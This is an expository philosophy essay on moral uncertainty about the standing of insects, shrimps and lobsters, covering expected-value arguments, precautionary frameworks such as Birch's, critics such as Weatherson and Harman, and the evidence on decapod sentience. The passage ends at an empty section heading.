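# Moral uncertainty about the value of different kinds of life, and whether it supports extreme conclusions

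## The argument from uncertain minds to extreme conclusions

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims are true, as distinct from uncertainty about facts. People are deeply uncertain in this way about which living things matter for their own sake and how much each matters compared with a human being. Philosophers and charities have recently taken up these questions for insects, crustaceans and worms. Nobody knows whether these animals feel anything, and they vastly outnumber people. According to an influential argument, these two facts together imply that such animals should come before people in many of our decisions.

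A donor with £20 to give away could buy four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years, according to MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The donor could instead help pay for machines that electrically stun farmed shrimps before slaughter, sparing them death by suffocation or in ice slurry. Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that supplies the machines, estimates on its results page, *(Shr)Impact*, that it helps about 1,400 shrimps per dollar per year, so £20 would help tens of thousands. The charity projects that figure from the volumes producers have agreed to stun, rather than from a count of shrimps. *Shrimp Welfare Project*, an outside assessment by Animal Charity Evaluators, estimates ten thousand shrimps per dollar, with very high uncertainty, and does not rule out a small risk that badly used stunners make the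 deaths worse.

Most people would choose the children and would not think the choice was close. We cannot conclude from the numbers alone that they are wrong, since a stunner changes the last minutes of a shrimp's life while a net may save a child's life, but they still have an argument to answer.

### The steps

1. There is some probability that the creatures in question (shrimps, insects, worms) are sentient.
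2. If they are sentient, their suffering has some weight beside human suffering.
3. There are very many of them.
4. Suffering adds up across individuals, so a great many small sufferings can outweigh a few large ones.
5. We ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.
6. So helping these creatures takes priority over helping human beings.

As written, the conclusion does not quite follow, because "some" probability and "some" weight could be so small that no real population would be large enough to make up for them. Let *p* be the probability of sentience, *w* the weight of one creature's suffering as a fraction of a human's, and *N* the number of creatures we could help instead of one human. Suppose the help would do each creature as much good, relative to what it can feel, as it would do the human. Then the conclusion requires *p* × *w* × *N* to be greater than 1. It also requires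 that we know how to help them.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, give a numerical version of this argument. Suppose that our concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an average insect has a millionth of the human capacity. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so together they would count for as much as ten trillion people. Even if insects had only a 10% chance of being sentient, their expected weight would be about a hundred times that of all living humans. Neither assumption is eccentric, since classical utilitarians, who hold that we should produce the greatest total of pleasure over pain, accept something like the first, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the second not unreasonable.

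The philosopher Jeff Sebo has named two forms of the conclusion, which rely on different premises. The "rebugnant conclusion", from *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023), adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", on which a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small population of excellent ones. Sebo makes the large population ants. If they would enjoy more pleasure in total than the humans we could create instead, we should create the ants, other things being equal. This argument depends on the premise that welfare adds up, not on doubt about whether ants feel. "Pascal's bugging" adds uncertainty about sentience: even if microbes have only a tiny chance of being sentient, and could feel very little if they were, a large enough number of them could still dominate the total. Someone might therefore accept the conclusion about ants but resist the one about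 microbes, because only the second requires us to follow expected value even when the probabilities are tiny.

### What the terms mean

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A dog can feel the pain of a burnt paw, but a thermostat presumably feels nothing when it registers heat. Moral standing means mattering morally for one's own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral standing if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. A fingernail has no moral standing, and cutting one needs no justification.

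A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so someone who thinks a shrimp is as likely as not to feel pain has a credence of 0.5 that it does. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the well-known example of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. If the perfect cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though one of the other two drugs is certain to be better.

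The example explains why a low credence in shrimp sentience does not defeat the argument. Under uncertainty, the action we ought to take can differ from the one most likely to turn out best, so there can be good reason to protect a creature that probably feels nothing. Wild Animal Initiative's *Handling uncertainty about moral patienthood* (2019) applies this to insects, which are so numerous that their welfare may be worth working on even if we are only 10% confident that they are sentient.

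Two more terms concern the weight *w*, and people often confuse them. A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time, usually stated as a fraction of the human range. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* compares welfare to water and animals to buckets of different sizes. If a chicken's range were a tenth of ours, and pleasures and pains took up equal shares of each range, the worst thing a chicken could feel would be a tenth as bad as the worst thing a human could feel.

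Moral weight is how much a being's interests count in a decision relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, derives moral weight from capacity for welfare (the welfare range multiplied by lifespan) under four assumptions: utilitarianism; hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly; symmetry between pleasures and pains of equal intensity; and the principle that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Without the last assumption, a being's moral weight can differ from its welfare range. On a hierarchical view, equal experiences count for more in some species than in others, so a chicken with a tenth of the human welfare range might have a hundredth of the human moral weight.

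### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Shrimp in ice slurry soon stop moving, and for years people took this to mean that the method killed effectively. Global Seafood Alliance's *UK-based Shrimp Welfare Project believes humane slaughter will play a large role* describes a project that set out to record the animals' neural activity to learn whether the cold merely paralyses them. This kind of uncertainty is factual, and better instruments can reduce it.

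Moral uncertainty would remain even if we could measure exactly what a shrimp feels. We could still doubt whether its pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human, and whether a creature's moral standing comes from feeling or simply from being alive. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows every relevant fact about what spending it on bed nets would do. She still does not know whether she may spend it on a restaurant meal instead, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

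The distinction matters to the argument because some philosophers would let only factual doubt into the calculation. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's evidence about the facts, but not on their doubts about the principles. If they are right, a 30% credence that all suffering counts equally does not belong in the product *p* × *w* × *N*. Many others find this hard to accept, since people have to decide what to do without knowing the true principles.

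With animals, though, the line is hard to draw. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes that policymakers ask whether a creature is "a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither" instead of asking "Is it sentient?" Birch defines a sentience candidate partly as a creature for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in making policy. "Irresponsible" is a moral word, so the classification is partly moral even though it looks zoological. The donor with £20 has reason to care about the result, because Birch lists caridean shrimps as sentience candidates but penaeid shrimps, the group that includes the main farmed species, only as investigation priorities. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note, some animals in that lower category might be just as sentient but less studied.

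Values may also enter earlier, in the research itself, such as when someone decides how much evidence of pain is enough. The commentary *Sentience and society* objects on these grounds to Birch's division of labour, in which experts assess the evidence and the public then deliberates about what to do. Briffa (2026), who is sympathetic to the research, also treats how to define and measure sentience as unresolved.

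Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show that ignorance about minds and ignorance about ethics are not independent, because theories of consciousness can also cast doubt on moral principles. If panpsychists are right that everything is conscious, then either pebbles have moral standing or consciousness is not enough for it. If nothing is conscious in the relevant sense, as some philosophers hold, then either nobody has moral standing or consciousness is not necessary for it.

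### What might give a creature moral standing

The numbered argument takes sentience as the ground of moral standing, and it has competitors.

- Rationality: Kant held that the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning is what demands respect.
- Potential: a being counts if it can develop such capacities, which brings in infants.
- Sentience: Birch, speaking to 80,000 Hours, agrees with Jeremy Bentham that the question is whether a being can suffer, and that language and reason are beside the point.
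- Life: anything with a good of its own, which can go better or worse for it, has some standing, and that includes trees.
- Species membership: being human is enough, or belonging to any species whose typical members have sophisticated minds.
- Relationships: standing, or a stronger form of it, comes from ties such as being someone's child or belonging to a community.

A shrimp has no moral standing if standing depends on rationality, potential or species, and has some if it depends on being alive. If standing depends on sentience, nobody knows whether a shrimp has any. These views can overlap. Many philosophers who reserve full moral standing for rational beings grant lesser standing to anything that can suffer. On their view, any pain a shrimp feels counts but may never outweigh a person's life.

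Falling back on rationality does not guarantee that humans keep the highest moral status, either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give a parallel argument in which any being that matches humans in conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights, and future AI systems do match them. They find it suspiciously self-serving for humans to claim that the only threshold that matters lies just below us and that there could be none above us.

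### Speculative premises, extreme conclusions and three responses

A premise is speculative here if informed people can give it values that differ by orders of magnitude and no observation now available would show who is wrong. Estimates of the number of insects are rough, but entomologists can correct them by sampling. The weight of an insect's suffering is speculative because no such correction is now possible. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* calls its numbers for farmed animals "placeholders".

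A conclusion is extreme if acting on it would overturn the priorities most people live by, and modest if it would only add a duty to them. The conclusion that we should stun shrimps before slaughter is modest. An extreme one, from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, is that we should raze London to prevent the deaths of insects and other small animals there. It would also be extreme to conclude that you should steer a runaway trolley into your neighbour to save a colony of ten million ants. An extreme conclusion can still be true, because this definition only compares it with what people already believe.

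Someone who finds the steps plausible and the conclusion absurd can still accept the conclusion, as Sebo does in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem wrong, and that self-interest, bias in favour of our own species and a poor feel for large numbers would make this conclusion seem wrong even if it were correct.

The opposite course is to reject a premise. One can deny that an ant's well-being can be compared with a person's, that the world with the most total pleasure is the best one, or that we must always bring about the best outcome. One can also refuse to let a tiny probability of enormous value settle a decision. Some critics take the absurdity of the conclusion as proof that a premise is false, though they cannot say which. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree with each other only that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves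 far less priority than it gives itself.

A third response is to accept the premises but refuse to act on them alone, as Sebo and Birch both do in practice. Sebo notes that we have little idea how to give insects good lives, especially species that produce vast numbers of young, most of which soon die. He adds that humanity's survival may allow far larger populations to flourish later, a defence of human priority that rests on another surprising conclusion. Birch asks citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that the panels avoid conclusions that defy common sense only because their members are human. They imagine a "Birch+" who keeps the principles, distrusts the panels and recommends something much more drastic.

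How long holding back stays justified depends on the reason for it. If we hold back because we do not know how to help, that reason no longer applies once we learn how, as Sebo concedes. Another reason is that nobody should stake so much on such doubtful numbers. This is an objection in principle, because it denies that we should always do what has the highest expected value, and anyone who makes it needs to propose another rule.

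## Whether doubt about a being's standing is a reason for caution

Drivers slow down at a blind corner, even though there is probably nobody behind it, because hitting someone would be very bad. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012) applies the same reasoning to meat. It argues that even someone who thinks killing animals for food is probably permissible should not be certain, and that if the killing is wrong, it is roughly as wrong as murder. Giving up meat risks nothing comparable, so the paper concludes that this person ought to give it up.

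According to the argument from moral risk, we should avoid an act that may be gravely wrong if we lose little by avoiding it. The argument for putting shrimps or insects first relies on the similar idea that a mere chance that a creature matters is a reason to act. Philosophers disagree about whether such a chance gives us any reason at all, and those who think it does disagree about how much it can require us to do.

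### Killing what might matter

Douglas wants to kill a pig for dinner because he likes the taste, though he has plenty of other food he would enjoy. He wonders whether the pig has the kind of moral standing that would make it wrong to kill and eat it, makes a reasonable effort to find out, cannot decide, and kills it anyway. Guerrero (2007) argues in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* that Douglas is blameworthy because he knew he was ignorant and had no weighty reason to take the chance, even though his ignorance was not his fault.

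The principle behind this verdict is that if you know you don't know whether a living organism has significant moral standing, you are to blame for killing it, unless you believe something of substantial moral significance compels you to. You are to blame even if the organism turns out to have no standing, just as someone who demolishes a building without checking for people inside is to blame even if it was empty. Guerrero also asks us to imagine extraterrestrials who are as unsure about us as we are about pigs. We would want them to follow the principle, and we would think they ought to.

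The pleasure of eating pork does not qualify for the exception, and neither does saving one of your twenty cars or sparing yourself a ten-mile walk in the sun, but saving a human infant does. We could make the exception exact by calculating expected value. If Douglas thinks there is a 50% chance that the pig has standing, and killing a pig with standing would be 100 units bad, he would need a benefit of more than 50 units. Guerrero rejects this reading because people rarely have such numbers, and prefers to ask whether the person takes the moral reasons as a whole to be decisive. His version therefore gives no figure for the badness of killing one insect that we could multiply by the number of insects.

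The obvious objection is that the principle forbids too much. Someone who is 95% confident that trees have no significant standing still doesn't know it, so she would be blameworthy for buying a wooden desk. Guerrero considers restricting the principle to people who are less than 80% confident that a being lacks such standing. That would excuse her, but not someone with real doubts about bacteria. He replies that the exception covers most of the alarming cases, since a sick person has a substantial moral reason to take antibiotics. He accepts the result in the remaining cases. For example, he thinks someone who is unsure whether trees have standing but sure that plastic doesn't should choose a plastic bag over a paper one, other things being equal.

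Guerrero extends the principle to pain and calls this version "Don't Know, Don't Injure". If you know that you don't know whether something can feel pain, you are to blame for doing something that would hurt it if it can, unless you believe that something morally significant compels you to. This version suits lobsters and shrimps better, since the main doubt about them is whether they feel anything.

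### How strong the reason is

In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) argues that people who have studied and rejected the arguments against eating meat still have reason to worry, because difficult moral reasoning often goes wrong even when we have all the facts. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship before he became an abolitionist. He had seen the cruelty of the trade while he still took part in it, but his view of what the facts meant changed only later, and he wrote that "custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes".

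Moller rejects two extreme positions. One is that we may always ignore moral risk. Suppose Frank, the dean of a medical school, can run a research project in two ways. All ten members of his ethics committee approve of plan B, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Even if A is in fact permissible, he seems not to care enough about avoiding wrongdoing. The other extreme is that we must never take a moral risk. That would require people to ruin their lives to avoid a minuscule chance of some trivial wrong, and it would leave them no permissible option whenever both acting and not acting were risky.

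Moller's own position is that moral risk gives us a reason to refrain, and that its strength depends on at least five things:

- how likely the act is to be wrong;
- how wrong it would be;
- what it would cost us to refrain;
- how far we are responsible for facing the choice;
- whether refraining carries moral risks of its own.

He does not claim that these combine by simple multiplication.

The last item severely limits the argument. Moller thinks it works for vegetarianism because hardly any moral view forbids us to avoid meat, so all the moral risk lies in eating it. The argument helps little with euthanasia or capital punishment, where there are serious moral risks either way. The donor with £20 also faces risks either way. If the money goes to shrimp stunners, some children will sleep without bed nets, and that may be gravely wrong too. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*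 extends a similar principle to charitable giving, where it can favour giving money away over keeping it. But the principle doesn't help a donor choose between two charities when passing over either might be wrong. We may therefore have a strong reason of caution not to eat shrimps without having one to put shrimps before children.

When Moller presented the paper, audiences were much more receptive if the main example was vegetarianism than if it was abortion, although the reasoning is the same. Some listeners may have been judging the argument by its conclusion.

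### The denial that moral doubt matters

*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) compares two people who each risk doing something wrong. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle of syrup. She is fairly sure that it is sweetener, but last week she kept arsenic in a similar bottle. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the biology and the philosophy and has concluded, correctly in the story, that eating steak is permissible, but she is not certain. Weatherson thinks Carla must leave out the syrup, but he denies that Martha has the same kind of reason to refuse the steak, because Carla doubts a fact, while Martha knows what will happen to the cow and doubts only whether that is wrong. He admits that this view is not intuitive.

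Weatherson's first argument is about what principle Martha could have violated. Suppose it is always wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. If Martha knows this principle, and knows that she is unsure whether eating steak is wrong but sure that eating tofu is permissible, she can deduce that eating steak is wrong, and then she is no longer unsure. So no one who accepted the principle could coherently be uncertain about a hard moral question with one safe answer. This does not refute Guerrero, whose principle is about blame and allows an exception, and Weatherson does not try to refute every such principle individually.

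Weatherson argues instead that Martha would need a strange motive to refuse the steak. She would be refusing it to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. She could not be doing it for the cow's sake, because she has already concluded that the cow's interests do not rule out her dinner. The philosopher Michael Smith calls this motive of avoiding wrongdoing a fetish. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and does not need the further thought that rescue is right. Weatherson compares Martha to a man who gets nothing out of paintings but has a colleague who believes that a good life consists largely of appreciating beauty. It would be odd for the man to visit galleries just in case the colleague is right.

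Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, raises an objection about blame. If what we ought to do depends on our moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a vile moral view ought to act on it, and we could not blame him for doing so. Harman thinks we plainly could, though she defends this premise only briefly. She also gives an example in which caution has an ugly result. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he gives this view a credence of 10%. If the alleged wrong is grave enough, caution requires him to break his promise. Harman says he should teach her, and that his daughter could rightly resent him if he refused.

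The example is awkward for anyone who weighs a possible wrong only by multiplying its gravity by its probability, because a moral view can then gain influence by treating an act as a graver wrong, even if the view is no more likely to be true. It is less awkward for Moller. Breaking the promise is probably wrong in itself, so the father faces moral risk either way, and Moller leaves open how to weigh the two risks.

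In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden argues that we have no use for a "super-subjective" sense of "ought" that allows for doubts about morality as well as doubts about the facts. He distinguishes it from what you objectively ought to do, which depends on how the world actually is, and what you subjectively ought to do, which allows only for your doubts about the facts. One reason he gives for treating the two kinds of doubt differently is that some facts are beyond our reach, so blameless ignorance of them excuses us, while moral truths are in principle available to anyone who reflects, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. He also objects that different moral theories have no common unit for measuring wrongness, which is a problem for anyone who wants to average over them.

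### Replies

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that we can act on moral doubt without caring about rightness as such, and that caring about it is not bad. The first claim seems correct in Martha's case, since she could refuse the steak out of concern for the cow, whose interests may matter more than she has concluded. Sepielli adds that how good someone's motives are does not settle what she ought to do.

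In *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, Sepielli (2017) proposes, against Harman, that moral views should count according to their probability on the evidence, not how confident a person feels. A bigot's certainty would then count for nothing unless he had good grounds for it. On this view, an act that allows for moral doubt is a person's best attempt to do what she really has reason to do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make a more modest claim, which *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* adopts. They call a choice appropriate if it would be rational for a morally conscientious person, meaning one who cares about doing right and avoiding wrong. Weatherson could accept that such a person exists and still doubt that we should want to be like her.

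*Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* points out that we can sometimes choose without a common unit. A diner might be unsure whether to accept common-sense morality or a view that forbids meat. Both permit the vegetable dish and only one permits the steak, so the diner can pick the vegetables without needing a common unit. This reasoning doesn't settle the choice between shrimps and children, because each option is worse on some view.

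Another objection to Weatherson is practical: nobody can follow the instruction to do whatever is in fact right. He replies that his opponents' advice about handling moral doubt has the same problem. Some of them advise doing what is most probably permissible, others what has the highest expected moral value, and the two can recommend different acts. Someone who doubts which advice is correct must still meet a standard that she may sincerely reject. This shows that no theory can adapt to all our doubts, but not that a theory should ignore every moral doubt. Weatherson also gives no rule that would help someone who is undecided about what to eat.

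### What survives if only factual doubt counts

Barbara is a police officer and a poor shot who has promised to practise today. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets at the shooting range. Harman says that Barbara obviously must not shoot, simply because she might kill someone.

A cook who drops a live lobster into boiling water, without knowing whether it can feel pain, is in Barbara's position rather than Martha's. He may be sure that it is wrong to cause agony for convenience, but unsure whether he is causing any. Weatherson similarly concedes that if you believe it is wrong to kill anything with a soul, and think there is a real chance that cows have souls, you act immorally by eating beef, and his argument is no defence. No experiment detects souls, so "factual" doubt in this debate means any non-moral doubt, including doubt about what consciousness is.

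The table separates the doubts that bear on a lobster.

| Doubt | Kind | Does it count if only factual doubt matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Can it feel pain? | Factual | Yes |
| How bad is the worst pain it can feel? | Factual | Yes |
| Does its pain count as much as an equal human pain? | Moral | No |
| Would being alive be enough to give it moral standing? | Moral | No |
| Can many small pains outweigh one great pain? | Moral | No |

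In the product *p* × *w* × *N*, this leaves doubt about *p*, the probability of sentience, and about the part of the weight *w* that comes from a creature's welfare range. The moral questions still matter, but what someone should do depends on their true answers, whatever anyone believes. A cook who is certain that a lobster's pain doesn't count fully must still give it full weight if it does. He may boil the lobster if its pain counts for nothing, even if doing so troubles him.

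The denial therefore gives no general protection to human beings. If classical utilitarianism is true, insects still outweigh people in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's calculation, because all the doubt in it is about facts. The denial does rule out appeals to a small credence in a more generous moral theory. Sebo makes such an appeal in Clearer Thinking's *Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs?* (2024). He says that even if he felt confident that a being must have consciousness, sentience and agency to matter, he would allow at least a 1% chance that this standard was too strict. He concludes that he ought to give some minimal consideration to a much wider range of beings. Harman and Weatherson could accept such reasoning about whether an insect feels, but not about whether a being must feel in order to matter.

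### Sebo's three principles and a lobster

Factual doubt about whether a being is sentient is enough to raise the question of how to treat it. Sebo's *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018) compares three answers. An incautionary principle permits us to treat the being as not sentient. A precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

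Suppose the cook could stun the lobster before boiling it. For illustration, suppose also that he has a credence of 0.3 that lobsters feel pain, that boiling would be 100 units bad for a lobster that did, and that the time and trouble of stunning would be 5 units bad for him.

Under the incautionary principle, he may boil the lobster even if his credence rises to 0.9, since he would still be unsure. He would then be taking a nine-in-ten chance of causing agony to save himself a little trouble, which is hard to defend if Carla was wrong to risk the syrup.

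Under the precautionary principle, the cook should stun the lobster, but the probability that it feels anything makes no difference. He would have to take the same trouble over a creature with a one-in-a-million chance of feeling. Suppose the kitchen catches fire and he has time to save either the lobster or his dog, and that each would suffer equally if it can suffer at all. The principle gives him no reason to prefer the dog, although he is almost certain that dogs feel pain.

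The expected value principle avoids both results. The expected harm of boiling is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is more than 5, so he should stun the lobster. If his credence were only 0.01, the expected harm would be 1 and he could skip the stunning. In the fire he should save the dog.

The third principle seems most plausible in the kitchen case, but it needs a probability and a value that nobody can measure well, and it sets no limit on how much large numbers can count. The second principle has a worse problem with large numbers if we add up suffering across individuals, because it treats every insect as though it were certainly sentient. Sebo thinks that either of these two is more plausible than the first. He concludes that we should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status, and that morality is more demanding, and we are clueless more often, than we might have thought. Someone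 who finds this too much could look for a different decision rule, or keep the idea of precaution but limit what it can require.

### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch takes the second course in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He starts from a duty that people with very different moral and religious views can share, the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally, recklessly or negligently. Suffering is gratuitous if no adequate reason justifies it. This duty leaves aside whether a lobster's pain counts as much as ours.

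The duty might protect any being that Birch counts as a sentience candidate. There must be a realistic possibility that the being is sentient, one that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and the evidence must be rich enough for us to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. Birch judges the first condition by whether the being would be sentient on at least one theory that informed people can reasonably hold given the evidence, rather than by a minimum probability. Theories with no evidence behind them do not qualify, which excludes microbes and pebbles even though some philosophers think that everything is conscious. The second condition matters because a farmer who merely suspects that an animal can suffer doesn't know what to change. If a being falls short but further research might make it a candidate, and our activities affect it, Birch calls it an investigation priority,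 which gives it a claim to research funding but not yet to regulatory protection.

Candidates do not automatically receive any particular protection, but their status gives us a duty to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risks we create for them. Going ahead without considering this is reckless or negligent. Birch offers four tests of proportionality, applied below to a proposed law that lobsters must be stunned before boiling.

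- Permissibility in principle: would the law itself require something that is wrong, such as violating somebody's rights?
- Adequacy: would it reduce the risk of suffering to a level that we can accept?
- Reasonable necessity: would something less burdensome do just as well?
- Consistency: does it fit how we respond to comparable risks, such as those to farmed fish?

These tests involve value judgements, so Birch assigns them to citizens' panels rather than scientists. The panel members, chosen at random, hear experts explain the evidence and where they disagree, and then recommend what to do. Elected governments make the final decision.

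The approach has already influenced legislation. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) recounts that earlier work by Birch and colleagues informed the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act covers lobsters, crabs, shrimps and octopuses, and created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered the effects of policy on animal welfare. It does not tell ministers how much an animal's life is worth relative to a person's.

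The framework does not produce a ranking of that kind. A being either is a candidate or is not, so there are no degrees of candidature to multiply by a population. The duty concerns suffering that we cause, so it falls on people who boil lobsters or farm shrimps and does not require a malaria charity to change its mission. Judging proportionality means comparing a precaution with the risk it addresses, so a panel can find that stunning is proportionate without knowing how shrimps compare with children. A panel may well think that a cheap measure is more urgent if it spares billions of animals, but it would be judging one measure at a time. No step requires it to add up the welfare of all species and serve whichever has the largest total.

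At least the main step of the framework also holds if moral doubt doesn't matter, because the doubt that triggers precautions is about a factual question, whether a being can suffer. The framework is more vulnerable to the objection behind Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's "Birch+", that its precautions may be far less than sentient animals deserve.

In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) raises this complaint about AI systems and adds that our estimates of their chances of sentience are too uncertain for us to decide which systems deserve precautions. He sees a similar problem with refusing to build any AI whose consciousness is in doubt, since people also disagree about which systems those are. He would instead ask whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Similarly, we can rule out colour experience in sharks because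 they lack colour vision, even without knowing whether they are conscious. Mikeda keeps the precautionary approach but grades the duties by the strength of the evidence, from documenting design decisions at the lowest level to full protection at the highest. The companion app Replika reaches only the lowest level that carries any duties specific to consciousness.

### Caution as part of good character

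In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals with Uncertain Sentience* (2017), Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe argue that a decent person pays attention to animals that might be sentient, such as fish, snails and insects, and takes care over how they fare. Someone with this virtue notices the snails on a wet path as creatures that may matter. That would be a considerable change for many of us, and Knutsson and Munthe expect it to affect what people do, though they do not claim to know exactly how. Their view is about what kind of person to be, and it is meant to complement principles about action.

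Weatherson doesn't object to all arguments of this kind. He accepts that we have a reason to avoid the risk of acting from a vice such as cowardice. Guerrero's principle might rest on the same idea, and Weatherson is no longer sure that his case against moral caution succeeds against it. But he thinks that such reasons can be weak. It may be cowardly to eat meat that someone else has killed for you, but this is doubtful and the vice is not terrible, so other considerations can easily outweigh it. A person who steps around the snails could still spend the £20 on bed nets.

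## How a probability of sentience is reached

The cook's credence of 0.3 that lobsters feel pain was invented for illustration. Anyone who actually uses the product *p* × *w* × *N* needs to base *p* on evidence, but a lobster cannot report what it feels. Brown and Birch note in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain?* that there is also no conclusive, well-validated test of sentience for such animals.

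Researchers use the marker method. They start with humans, who can say when they are in pain, and identify behaviours and features of the nervous system that accompany pain. Then they check which of these another species has. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) points out that finding a marker may not prove that an animal feels pain, but it can still affect our estimate of how likely this is.

How much a marker should raise our credence depends on how often it would turn up in animals that feel nothing. Suppose we start with a 10% credence that a species is sentient, and that a marker would appear in 90% of sentient species and 60% of species without feelings. Finding the marker should raise our credence to about 14%. Four such markers would raise it to 36% if they were independent, but if a single learning mechanism produces all four, they count as only one and our credence should stay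 at 14%. Nobody knows the true percentages, because humans are the only species we know for certain to be sentient.

### Crabs, octopuses and eight criteria

Birch, Burn and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies for their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021). They assessed octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives against eight criteria, and recorded how confident they were that each group met each one. The table gives their results for three groups.

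| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors (nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli) | Very high | High | High |
| Brain regions that integrate information | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Connections between nociceptors and those regions | High | Low | Low |
| Responses that painkillers or anaesthetics alter | High | Very high | Medium |
| Trade-offs between threat and reward | Medium | Low | Low |
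| Flexible protection of an injured part | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Associative learning | Very high | High | Low |
| Valuing painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

Birch and colleagues count high or very high confidence that a group meets three criteria as substantial evidence of sentience, five as strong evidence and seven as very strong evidence. Octopuses reach seven and true crabs five. Penaeid shrimps, the main farmed group, reach only one, but scientists have barely studied them, and low confidence means only that the evidence is thin. Birch and colleagues were not confident that any group failed any criterion. They recommended that British law protect all decapods, because the law already generalises from laboratory rats to other vertebrates.

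The evidence on self-protection comes from simple experiments. In one, described in *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, researchers brushed one antenna of each glass prawn with acetic acid or caustic soda. The prawns rubbed that antenna against the tank wall and pulled it repeatedly through their pincers. Shore crabs with acid on one eye held that eye down in its socket for longer than crabs brushed with water. Brown crabs whose claw had been twisted off, as happens in fisheries, picked at the wound. In each case the animal attended to the injured part, which a general startle response would not explain.

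Critics complained that nobody had replicated the prawn experiment. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* reports similar results from a later test on the prawns' eyestalks. Replication does not settle whether the grooming indicates pain, though, since wiping off a caustic chemical would benefit a prawn whether or not it hurts.

The trade-offs an animal makes might be more informative. Humans can compare very different things, such as money and standing in the cold, by how good or bad they feel. If an animal puts up with more harm for a better reward, it may be comparing the two in the same way. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) treats this as an argument from analogy with humans, and considers it weaker for hermit crabs and bumblebees than for rats, which, like us, have a midbrain and a neocortex.

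Each of the eight criteria counts for one point, although some are much stronger evidence than others. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the review's foreword, thinks that valuing painkillers when injured would be convincing evidence of sentience on its own, but that some associative learning could happen without sentience. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* finds no evidence that any crustacean or insect prefers painkillers.

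"Strong evidence" of sentience does not necessarily mean a high probability of it. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that nobody has claimed that meeting five criteria puts the probability of sentience above any particular value, even 50%. Unconscious humans still have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the connections between them, and they respond to painkillers. Rats without a functioning upper brain protect their injuries flexibly, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations.

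Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five with the example of birds. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, though not to those in research or agriculture. The evidence available then would have satisfied only three of the eight criteria. If the lawmakers were right to act on that evidence, five should be enough for some precautions now. This seems a fair argument about precaution, but we can't get a value for *p* from it.

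### The newest insect experiments

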